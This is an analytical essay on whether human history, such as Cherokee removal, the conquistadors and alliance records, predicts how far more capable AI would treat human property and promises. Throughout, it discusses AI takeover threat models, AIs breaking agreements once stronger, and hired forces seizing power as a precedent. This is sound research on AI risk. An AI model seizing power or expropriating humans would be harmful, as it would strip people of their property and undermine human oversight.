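# What Human History Can and Cannot Tell Us About Living With Far More Capable AI

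## The question and the opposed readings of history

Far more capable AI, which many authors call superintelligence, means AI systems that greatly exceed humans at planning, research, persuasion and coordination. Nobody has built such a system, so people who want to predict how one would treat humans have little direct evidence, and many of them turn to history. Strong human groups have dealt with weaker ones for thousands of years. They have kept or broken treaties with them, and have taken their land or let them keep it. A precedent is a past case that someone uses as evidence about how a new case will go. A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that affects the outcome.

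People draw two opposite lessons from the precedent of the United States' dealings with Native Americans. Some see a warning, because settlers and their government wanted the land, had the means to take it, and took it despite the treaties. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of his podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan sums up how writers on AI risk use such cases. They argue that technologically advanced societies sometimes encounter less advanced ones, kill them and take their things, so property may not be safe from a far more advanced party.

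The other reading is that the takings were a mistake that harmed the strong side too. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, takes this view in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Under President Thomas Jefferson, he writes, federal policy pushed tribes towards modern farming, which needs much less land than hunting, so that they could give up the rest without ruin, and the Cherokees went along with it. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke the agreements, took the Cherokees' land and sent them to Oklahoma. Tribes further west concluded that they could not trust American promises, and Assadi thinks this made the wars with them longer and costlier. He does not estimate the added cost, and he told Filan that he is no expert on this part of history.

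Both readings agree that the Cherokees lost their land, and it would have helped them little to learn that the other side had miscalculated. Assadi concedes that even Jefferson's plan amounted to a half-forced sale. So it matters how much the strong side takes. Expropriation is the taking of property without the owner's consent or fair payment. It is total if the taker leaves almost nothing, and partial otherwise. Assadi claims that total expropriation is rare and seldom profitable. When Filan pressed him on partial expropriation, he granted that it can be profitable and said that Jefferson's version was economically rational, though he did not call it just.

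What can we learn from past dealings between strong and weak humans about a future in which AI is the strong party and all humans are the weak one? The practical concern is whether AI systems would keep agreements with humans and leave their land, savings and company shares alone.

### Four readings of the record

The most hopeful answer is that law and property usually survive a power shift, meaning a change over time in which party would win a conflict and with what losses. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, most wanted weak, vulnerable ones of low status. Some two dozen experts at a workshop the weekend before the post were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have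 the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked what matters most. He compared the choice to picking a new country to live in. You would hardly look for one whose people were sickly and unintelligent, or choose it by reading surveys of their values. You would want people you know and like, cheap goods, and a place where you need not fear for your life or belongings.

Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so whether the locals respect a foreigner's property matters much more than whether they value those skills. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably in that world if the robots keep the peace with humans by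 the same law they use among themselves. One reader commented on the post that such a law would also have to stop any single party from gathering all the power.

Hanson's retiree is a thought experiment, and Assadi adds historical evidence. He says most conquerors let existing owners keep much of their property. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own things, so that they come to depend on the same property system as humans. An AI that helped to rob humans would then weaken the rules that protect its own holdings, and might be robbed next. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal, which also relies on contract and property rights to keep the peace between humans and AIs. As Assadi describes it, their version assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, while his is meant to hold even if humans do no useful work. He told Filan that the risk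 of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10 percent under his proposal, and perhaps twice that without it. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that rejects the belief that property will last, names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who expect today's shares to keep their value through the arrival of advanced AI.

Others look to the history of conquest. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, starts from the conquistadors, a few hundred of whom could bring down an empire with the help of local allies. He concludes that a small force whose technology and cunning are better, but not vastly better, can sometimes quickly overpower a much larger society, so a takeover by a small AI is less far-fetched than people suppose. He also says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about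 AI. When readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that dealings between human groups are the right comparison. They expect the capability gap between AI and humans to be so wide that the way humans treat animals is a better one. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that humans never respected the property of the dodo. They add that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hens, so an AI that took things from humans could still look perfectly trustworthy to other AIs. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They say this arrangement would not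 last, though they do not claim to know when or how the human residents would end it.

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, emphasizes incentives. His paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a simple model and uses Viking raiders and feudal lords to illustrate its general logic. He argues that the worst outcome for humans occurs only if they cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI cares little about the future. If any of these conditions is missing, humans fare better, though that can still mean the AI taxes them as it pleases and gives nothing in return.

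These positions conflict less directly than they first appear to. Kokotajlo's cases bear on whether a small but abler party can win, while Assadi asks whether the winner gains by taking everything. A conqueror may win easily and still prefer to collect taxes. Assadi makes an exception for Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed the native society almost completely, which he attributes to the enormous gap between the two sides and the lack of any property system that included both. He accepts that a powerful society of AIs would be dangerous in the same way if it appeared suddenly and apart from human society. Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap between AIs and humans will be of that kind or worse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which differences between the historical cases and AI matter, and how much. Thompson's approach depends less on finding a close precedent, but it needs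 assumptions about what an AI would gain from humans and how patient it would be, which the historical cases cannot directly supply.

### Repeated dealings, patience and promises

Several of these arguments use a small amount of game theory, the study of how parties choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. Suppose a restaurant owner buys vegetables from a farmer every week and pays on Friday. If she pays, she makes a profit of 100 that week. If she keeps both the vegetables and the money, she makes 300, but the farmer never delivers again and she earns nothing more from vegetables. If they dealt only once, she would make more by cheating. In repeated dealings, where both expect to meet again, the fear of losing future deliveries can keep her honest even if the town has no court.

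How well this works depends on how much she cares about next week. The discount factor, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next week is worth 90 to her today, and the same profit a week later is worth 81. A higher number means a more patient person. The value of paying the farmer every week is

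100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ)

and the value of cheating is 300, once. Paying is at least as good when 100 / (1 − δ) ≥ 300, which works out to δ ≥ 2/3.

If the owner could make 40 a week from a second, worse supplier after cheating the first, cheating would be worth 300 + 40δ / (1 − δ), and she would stay honest only if δ were at least about 0.77. If the second supplier were as good as the first, no δ below 1 would be enough. Her patience therefore protects the farmer only if losing him would leave her worse off. The chance that the relationship will end anyway has much the same effect as impatience. An owner with a δ of 0.95 who sees only a 60 percent chance of still being in business next week should treat the future as if her δ were 0.57, and in the first version of the story she would cheat. Thompson's argument that a patient AI would hold back from taking everything rests on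 this kind of comparison.

A different difficulty arises when the balance between the two parties is going to change. Suppose the owner asks the farmer to build an expensive greenhouse for a vegetable that only her restaurant buys, and promises a high price for five years. Both would gain. But once the greenhouse is built, the farmer will have no other customer for the vegetable, and she will have good reason to cut the price. She may be sincere today, but the farmer can see that she will be tempted later, so he does not build. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Assadi lists commitment problems and information that only one side has as the two main obstacles to agreement between fully rational parties.

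The usual remedy is a contract that a court will enforce. The court is a third party, someone outside the bargain whose judgment, rivalry or future dealings give the stronger side a reason to keep it. An AI's promise to leave human property alone once it is the stronger side has the same structure as the owner's promise about the greenhouse, but it is much less clear who the third party would be.

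### Where AI stands in October 2026

No present AI system is far more capable than humans across the board, and what these systems can do is uneven. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so they can be roughly ranked by general ability. Assadi points out that the skills of AI models also go together, but in a different pattern. At the start of 2026, the best models beat almost all professional programmers at competitive programming problems and could write convincingly about Chinese dynastic history, yet they had trouble booking a flight. No school year or university degree corresponds to this profile. Assadi's examples of weakness date from January and are a poor guide to the newest systems, because the field has moved quickly. Salib and Goldstein, writing in June, thought that progress was if anything speeding up.

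Salib and Goldstein write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, borrowing OpenAI's phrase, as a system that can outperform humans at "most economically valuable" tasks. This is a lower bar than the one for far more capable AI, since a system could do most jobs better than the people who now hold them and still lack a wide lead in persuasion or long-range planning.

Assadi expects AIs to pass humans in one skill after another over many years. He thinks the Tasmanian case will not be repeated because, for much of that time, each side will need the other and both will use the same banks, contracts and courts. He gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that they far surpass everyone else before anyone can build many more chips. If that figure is much too low, the long shared period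 his reading relies on may never happen. Humans are still the stronger party, so any agreement with an AI about human property would be made before power shifts and would have to hold afterward.

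## When a past case is evidence about a new one

Hanson's retiree, Assadi's conquerors and the dodo that Yudkowsky and Soares mention all appear in arguments by analogy. Someone who argues this way observes that two things are alike in some respects and infers that they are alike in another. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new one the target. Here the source is past dealings between a strong party and a weak one, and the target is a future in which AI is the strong party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for such inferences, but philosophers have proposed tests that catch many of the bad ones.

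### Similarities, differences and open points

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, laid out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Some rows record known similarities and others known differences. The remaining rows hold open points, which are features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion of the argument starts out as one of these open points. The Cherokee precedent might look like this in her scheme:

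| | United States and the Cherokees | Far more capable AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | The stronger side could use what the weaker side owned | The same |
| Known similarity | The weaker side could not win a war | The same, if the AI is as capable as people suppose |
| Known difference | Both sides were human | Only one side is human |
| Known difference | Settlers wanted land for farming | An AI does not eat |
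| Open point | Other tribes learned to distrust American promises | Would anyone remain whose distrust mattered? |
| Conclusion at issue | The stronger side broke its agreements and took the land | Would the AI do so? |

The rows show how similar the two cases are, and the columns show how the features of each case are related, usually as causes and effects. People arguing over a precedent tend to compare across the rows, with one adding similarities and the other adding differences. The AI column has a further weakness, because nobody has observed the system it describes and some of the similarities are only assumed.

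An old argument for life on other planets has the same problem. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that all turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them. John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about the planets that a few shared features proved nothing. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, judged Reid less harshly because his claim was so modest. Both reactions make sense for AI. The Cherokee precedent gives some support to the claim that an AI might take human property, but much less to the claim that it would.

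Counting the similarities and differences between two cases gives a result that depends on how one lists them. Mill thought that with enough knowledge one could judge an analogy by counting. If two things agree in nine of ten known properties, he argued, the chance that they agree in a further one is 0.9. But one could split the row "both sides were human" into four, for shared diseases, shared emotions, similar lifespans and the ability to intermarry, and the analogy would look far worse although nobody had learned anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the person drawing up the list is rarely neutral, since an advocate of the analogy will dwell on similarities and a critic on differences.

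Some similarities are also irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

### What produced the outcome

Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected with the outcome in the source, and that no essential part of that connection had been shown to be missing from the target. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by treating heat as a flowing fluid. When they found that heat does not keep its total quantity as it moves, as a fluid does, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, however many other resemblances remained.

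In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Paul Bartha built a fuller theory on the same idea. He asks the arguer to state exactly how the shared features are connected with the outcome in the source, which shows which features are critical. The arguer must then have some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and the source and target must not be known to differ in any critical feature. Other differences do not count against the argument.

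The restaurant owner from the previous section pays the farmer because they will deal again, because she cares enough about the future, and because losing him would leave her worse off. This explanation doesn't depend on what they trade or on her being human. An AI that met the same three conditions would have the same reason to pay, however much it differed from her in other ways. If any of the three were missing, it would lack that reason, even if it resembled her in everything else. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy in a way that fits this example, as the same system of relations holding across different sets of things, whether or not the things are alike.

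One case can be evidence about another despite many differences between them, as long as those differences don't affect the mechanism they share. Galileo saw points of light on the Moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens on Earth when the morning sun reaches mountaintops before the valleys. He inferred that the Moon has mountains and made a reasonable estimate of their height. The Moon would do badly on a count of similarities to Earth because it lacks air and liquid water, but neither is the reason high ground catches the light first.

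The analogy between the Earth and the Moon also failed in one respect. John Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that the Moon's low areas resemble the Earth's seas but contain no water. He groups this with the supposed canals on Mars and the ether, a substance that physicists once thought must carry light as air carries sound. In each example the mechanism was real in the familiar case, since water does fill seas and air does carry sound, but some part of it was missing in the new one. Anyone who borrows a mechanism from history therefore has to check separately that its parts will be present in the AI case.

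A difference between two cases can even strengthen an argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might have existed on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold. Similarly, suppose a government broke a treaty although its own courts and churches objected. An AI with no courts or churches to restrain it differs from that government in a way that makes a breach more likely.

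This way of reasoning requires the arguer to have the right mechanism, and a single episode usually fits several. One historian might explain the Cherokees' removal by the settlers' hunger for land, another by the ambitions of Jackson's party, and Assadi's account adds a miscalculation about what later enemies would learn. Each explanation makes different features critical and so leads to different advice about AI. A known mechanism is not always necessary, however. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth. He was right, but he also had the advantage of being able to propose an experiment.

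### Counting cases

Someone who does not trust any mechanism can instead find a reference class, a group of past cases like the new one, and use the share that turned out a certain way as the estimate. This works very well for some questions. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too, so their past was a better guide than their plans. Yudkowsky compares the new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls. The earlier essays differ from the new one no more than they differ from one another, and much the same forces are at work each time.

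Whether AI is in the same barrel as past human powers is the very point in dispute. One way to handle the doubt is to give the class only partial weight. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in 70 percent of past cases the stronger side broke its agreement. Suppose also that you would put the chance of a breach by an AI at 30 percent if you ignored history, and that you give 25 percent credence to the idea that AI belongs to the class. The blended estimate is

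0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 17.5% + 22.5% = 40%

The historical cases raised your estimate by ten points, where full confidence in the class would have raised it by forty. Suppose a friend starts from the same 30 percent and the same 25 percent credence but prefers a class in which only 10 percent of strong parties broke faith. The friend arrives at 25 percent. Neither of you has made an arithmetic error, and the whole gap between your estimates comes from the choice of class.

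Yudkowsky calls this game reference class tennis. His example is the prediction that AI will improve itself and transform the world. One writer on the same blog classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, whose success rate he took to be zero. Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. He preferred to reason from causes instead, toward weak and vague predictions.

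In the comments on the post, Hanson objected that causal stories also rest on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that we should ask how well those abstractions have worked for others who relied on them. He also proposed earlier contacts between peoples as the obvious class of cases to compare with a future meeting with aliens. Another participant asked why we should not extrapolate from a trend of those contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and so expect extremely peaceful aliens. The same challenge applies to AI, because people who agree to use the history of human contact can still disagree over whether to use its average or its trend.

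A large number of cases helps less than it seems to if they share a common cause. Imagine twelve treaties that one colonial empire signed with twelve peoples. The same ministry wrote the instructions, the same prices drew settlers inland, and a change of government in the capital affected all twelve at once. Let r be the correlation between any two outcomes, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. Statisticians measure scatter by variance. If a single case has variance σ², the average of n cases with correlation r has variance

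σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

while the average of m independent cases has variance σ² / m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 12 and an invented correlation of r = 0.5, m is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8, so the twelve treaties provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. If near 70 percent of them were breached, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that figure, is about 34 percentage points, compared with about 13 for twelve independent cases. Adding more treaties from the same empire hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, or 2, so one treaty from each of five unconnected powers would be better evidence than a thousand from this empire.

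The correlation weakens the evidence only when we are trying to learn about something outside the empire. If we wanted to predict the empire's thirteenth treaty, it would help that the same ministry was still in charge. An AI would not take instructions from that ministry, so the earlier treaties are weaker evidence about what it would do.

### Which cases survive to be counted

Even a careful count covers only the cases that left a trace, and these are not a fair sample. Peoples who were destroyed early or completely left few records of their own. The only account may be their destroyers', or there may be none if the destroyers could not write. This makes the past look milder than it was and hides the cases that matter most to anyone worried about extinction.

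Treaties are also a biased sample of encounters. A strong party has little reason to negotiate with people who have nothing to trade and cannot hurt it, so treaties are more common where the weaker side had some leverage. In another made-up example, the weaker side has furs to sell or warriors to fear in forty of a hundred encounters. It gets a treaty in all forty but later loses its land in twelve. In the other sixty, it has no leverage and gets no treaty, and it loses its land in forty-eight. A historian who counts only treaties finds that 30 percent of the weaker peoples lost their land, but the figure for all the encounters is 60 percent. The lower figure would be the right starting point for AI only if humans will still have something to trade with it or some way to threaten it.

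Writers then favor the striking cases among those recorded. Three hundred men bringing down an empire makes a better story than a border that two peoples respected for a century, and Kokotajlo's three conquistadors all won. This bias makes the past look more violent and treacherous than it was, so it works against the other two biases, but nobody knows how large any of them is, and we have no reason to think they cancel out. A researcher can reduce this third bias by fixing a rule for choosing cases before looking at outcomes, such as taking every treaty that a given state signed between two dates. But no such rule can add the peoples who left no record or the treaties that nobody offered.

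One long catalogue of AI risks describes thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and gives selected precedents for each, from the Norman conquest of England to prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. The section on hired soldiers who turn on their employers has ten entries, including the Praetorian Guard, who murdered one Roman emperor and auctioned the throne to another; the Mamluks, slave soldiers who replaced the Egyptian dynasty that had bought them; and the Wagner Group, a private army that marched toward Moscow in 2023.

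A list of cases in which a hired force seized power from its employer is good evidence that this can happen. The Praetorians are a counterexample to the claim that a ruler's own guards would never seize power because he pays them and wrote their orders. The cases also show roughly how it happens. The hired force gains control of the palace gates, the forts or the treasury before anyone thinks of it as a rival. That gives people something specific to watch for when they hand important work to AI systems.

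The list cannot be used to estimate how often hired soldiers betray their employers, because it omits those who served out their contracts and went home. Ten betrayals would be a rate of 83 percent if there had been twelve comparable forces in history, but 1 percent if there had been a thousand. The author also writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" find that their most urgent task is to grab power, but supporting that claim would require evidence about the movements that did not. The variety of the examples does not solve this problem. A prion and a cavalry charge work by different mechanisms, so the success of one is not evidence of how often the other succeeds.

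### Using weak evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about the value of such evidence in 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to an email list on the future of technology, Yudkowsky (2005) held that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support a forecast of its date. He wanted cases that are close to independent draws from one source, and he suspected that people pick their analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title that there are many ways to make useful comparisons without so strict a condition.

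Hanson's point is a good one, and it applies to agreements with AI as well. We have no direct case of far more capable AI dealing with humans, but people who refuse to consult history will still have an opinion. An estimate like the 30 percent in the first illustration has to be based on something, and intuition about machines nobody has encountered is not obviously a better basis than a few thousand years of strong parties dealing with weak ones. Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. Archaeologists rely on resemblances when they have little other evidence. To interpret marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots, they looked at living potters in Peru, who use such marks to tell their own work apart when several of them share a kiln. Some archaeologists and philosophers recommend combining moderately good analogies of this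 sort with other kinds of evidence, so that the conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

Yudkowsky's own record gives Hanson some further support. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he argued that two things that share one property need not share another, and he mocked the hope that a computer network would think because the brain is also a network. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a later reader commented that the passage had aged poorly. The loose resemblance was a better guide for research than he allowed. But people remember this striking case because the analogy worked out, and Norton's canals and ether are counterexamples.

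The reply that weak evidence is still evidence therefore seems right, as long as the evidence changes the estimate only by a suitably small amount. But a resemblance that has no connection with the outcome, like that between swans and line segments, is not evidence, and adding more such resemblances doesn't help. Norton thinks an analogy can only be justified by a particular fact about the two cases, which people have to investigate case by case, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula. When the question is whether an AI would keep its promises to humans, the relevant facts include whether it would still gain anything from human work and whether anyone else could punish it for breaking them.

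## Agreements when one side grows stronger

States have often had to decide whether to keep a promise after growing stronger. Political scientists have tallied how they behaved under one well-documented kind of agreement, the military alliance, in which states promise to help each other in a war, stay neutral, or at least not attack each other.

### How often states honor alliances

When war tests an alliance, states do what they promised about 75 percent of the time, according to *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003). Studies from the 1980s had found rates of only 27 and 23 percent, but they measured whether a state joined its ally's war, as *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defense research institute, explains. Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues checked what each treaty required. For example, the United States had promised members of SEATO,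 a Cold War pact, help only against communist aggression, so it broke no SEATO promise by staying out of Pakistan's 1971 war with India.

Leeds then asked which states were responsible for the quarter of alliances that were broken. Alliances take effort to form, so leaders seldom sign one that they already plan to violate. She therefore expected violations where something had changed since the signing, or where a state would lose little by breaking its word. As she expected, states were more likely to violate an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it, and major powers and non-democracies broke more promises than other states did. This gives some statistical support to the worry about commitment problems, but a state whose power changed did not necessarily outgrow its ally, since both may have grown together.

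A later study by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) covered a longer period, from 1816 to 2003, and found lower rates. States honored half of their commitments and only 41 percent of their promises to defend an ally. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances in the study's data before 1945 and 43 afterward. Her percentages fit these counts if states kept 36 of the 59 earlier promises (61 percent) and 6 of the 43 later ones (14 percent).

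Part of that fall comes from the way the method counts. The data include only wars between states that killed at least 500 people in battle within a year. An ally counts as having joined only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the American navy escorted supply ships and the islands held out, but the method counts this as a broken promise. The United States had promised to defend both sides in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The attacks of September 11, 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause, are excluded because the attackers were not a state.

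The count also leaves out alliances that deter attackers. Storm calculates that war tested 53 percent of the defense alliances active before 1945, but only 19 percent of those active afterward. If aggressors pick victims whose allies look unreliable, the tested alliances will be less reliable than average. In the newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that war invoked over two hundred years. The paper also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traces it to a few closely related cases. Like the twelve treaties of one empire, these cases provide less evidence than their number suggests.

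Two-thirds would be a poor starting estimate for AI, however. An alliance usually requires a state to risk its soldiers' lives in someone else's war, so the state can break its promise by doing nothing. To keep a promise about human property, an AI would only have to refrain from taking it. That might be much easier, but the temptation to break the promise might also be much greater. Leeds's finding about change after signing seems more useful than the overall rate because it concerns why promises are broken.

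### Terms that worsened with the balance of power

The treaties between the United States and Native American tribes are closer to the AI case, because one side eventually became so strong that the other could hardly refuse it. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) summarizes Spirling's 2012 study of about 600 of these treaties, signed between 1784 and 1911. He used software to compare the wording of every pair of treaties, then placed them all on a single scale based on the results. He interpreted the scale as running from mild to harsh terms for the tribes, using treaties that historians already regarded as typical as a guide.

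In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native American tribes, which gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements. Arthur Spirling found that the terms changed little after this reform. They had turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power.

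Plains Humanities, a reference site on the Great Plains, describes a similar change. It says the colonizing powers at first negotiated because they could not defeat the tribes in war, but after 1812 the population balance shifted against the tribes and treaties became a way to acquire land, often by fraud or under duress. In colonial times, by contrast, the Iroquois had enough power to press their own interests in negotiations, according to *Indian Treaties Redux*, a review in Commonplace of Colin Calloway's history of the treaties.

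Spirling's scale measures what the parties wrote down, not whether they kept to it, so a generous treaty that settlers ignored would score better than a harsh one that the government kept. The timing also allows other explanations, because the tribes that signed in the 1820s were not all the same as those that signed in the 1790s, and demand for cotton land had risen in the meantime.

His conclusion about institutions is also too broad for the evidence. The reform moved the bargaining from one part of the American government to another, and the tribes had no vote in either. The reform was also partly a result of the power shift. According to *Reservations and Federal Power*, the House could end treaty-making because the federal government had grown much stronger. So the study suggests that changing who negotiates for the strong side does little, but it doesn't show whether a veto or an independent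 court would have helped the weak side. Even in 1871, Congress agreed to honor the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, as American Indian magazine's *1871* points out, and some tribes later relied on those treaties to win court cases.

### The Cherokees

In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not given up. It also promised them farm tools so that they could become "herdsmen and cultivators," so the policy that Assadi credits to Jefferson began under George Washington. Jefferson continued it less kindly than the word "farming" suggests. In a private 1803 letter, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. In 1802, his administration had promised Georgia that it would buy out the tribes' title to land within the state as soon as it could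 do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. That promise gave Georgia a claim on land that the United States had guaranteed to the Cherokees.

Assadi writes that the policy worked well for the Cherokees. By the late 1820s they had prosperous farms, a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script, and some owned cotton plantations worked by slaves. But by the time Jackson abandoned the policy, it was no longer yielding Cherokee land. After a large cession in 1819, the Cherokee government refused to sell any more. People who had built houses, mills and fences had more to lose by leaving, and their new institutions made them better able to refuse.

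Georgia lost patience and declared that its laws would apply in Cherokee territory from 1830. That year, by a House vote of 102 to 97, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their homes. Georgia then imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokees without a state license. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, because federal treaties recognized the Cherokees as a distinct nation with its own land. President Jackson did nothing to stop Georgia from keeping Worcester in prison until the following January and giving Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery.

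The United States still wanted a treaty, and in December 1835 about twenty Cherokees signed one at New Echota without authority from their elected government. They sold all the nation's remaining eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. John Ross, the principal chief, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838, under Jackson's successor, soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees who had stayed and forced them west. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 died.

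Removal may well have lost the US Treasury money, but it was a good bargain for some Americans. By 1837, removal treaties with the eastern tribes had opened about 25 million acres to settlers. At the government's minimum price of $1.25 an acre, that land was worth about $31 million, though good cotton land sold for more and the Treasury earned nothing from Georgia's lottery. Against this, the government had to pay the tribes, move them, and fight a seven-year war against the Seminoles of Florida, who refused to go. Historians commonly put the cost of that war alone at $30 to 40 million. But the pressure for removal had not come from the Treasury. Speculators and planters profited, and other people paid most of the cost. Claudio Saunt's history *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes both their profits and the heavy federal spending.

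Assadi's argument depends instead on the distrust that removal created among other tribes. The Seminole war is poor evidence for this, because major fighting began the day before the signing at New Echota. The main wars on the Plains came decades later, and the tribes there had more direct reasons for distrust, since the United States had broken promises to them too. Many of them still kept signing treaties, including those of Fort Laramie in 1851 and 1868. Distrust may nevertheless have made them fight longer. Showing that Cherokee removal was the cause would require evidence that Plains leaders cited it when they turned down an offer, or that they would otherwise have accepted. Assadi provides neither, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

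An earlier episode supports him better. In the 1780s, American soldiers evicted settlers from land that treaties reserved for the tribes, but more kept coming. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that by 1786 the Cherokees, Shawnees, Delawares and several other nations had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations. Warriors from the northern part of this alliance defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791, killing more than 600 soldiers in the second battle. Breaking promises was dangerous for the United States then because the people who had learned to distrust it could still beat it. By 1838 few of the eastern tribes could. Removal could therefore make every other tribe more suspicious and still do the United States much less harm than the same conduct had done fifty years before.

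### Tlaxcala

Tlaxcala, a league of four small states east of the Aztec capital, was already an enemy of the Aztecs when Cortés arrived in 1519. Its warriors fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Tlaxcala provides evidence for two claims about the Spanish. Kokotajlo writes that they later betrayed their native allies and took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed. Assadi observes that not even the conquistadors seized all the property of the people they conquered.

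No written treaty between Cortés and Tlaxcala is known to survive. The fullest lists of his promises come from Tlaxcalans who testified decades later, when they were asking the Spanish Crown for privileges and so had reason to remember them as generous. They said he made the promises in 1520, when the Aztecs had driven him out of their capital and he badly needed shelter. He offered Tlaxcala a share of the spoils, control of the neighboring city of Cholula, a fortress in the Aztec capital, and permanent freedom from tribute, according to their testimony.

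Tlaxcala got neither Cholula nor the fortress. Within a few decades it was sending the Crown 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year, roughly 12,000 bushels. If the witnesses were right, Spain broke several of its most important promises within a generation. Tlaxcala also lost the independence it had before the war and became subject to the Spanish king.

The Crown nevertheless gave Tlaxcala protections that most of Mexico lacked. Many native towns had to supply tribute and labor to an individual Spaniard under a grant called an *encomienda*. In 1535 the Crown promised never to hand Tlaxcala over to a private lord. A council of native nobles ran the province and kept its minutes in Nahuatl, their own language. In 1591, when Spain wanted settlers for its dangerous northern frontier, about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to go after obtaining noble status, freedom from tribute and the right to carry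 arms. Tlaxcala kept its own government, with one short interruption, until Mexico became independent in 1821.

Life in the province grew much worse during those three centuries, and the protections, though real, covered fewer and fewer people. Epidemics killed most of the population in the first hundred years. Spanish ranchers let cattle into the fields, and Spaniards acquired land there although the Crown had tried to keep them out.

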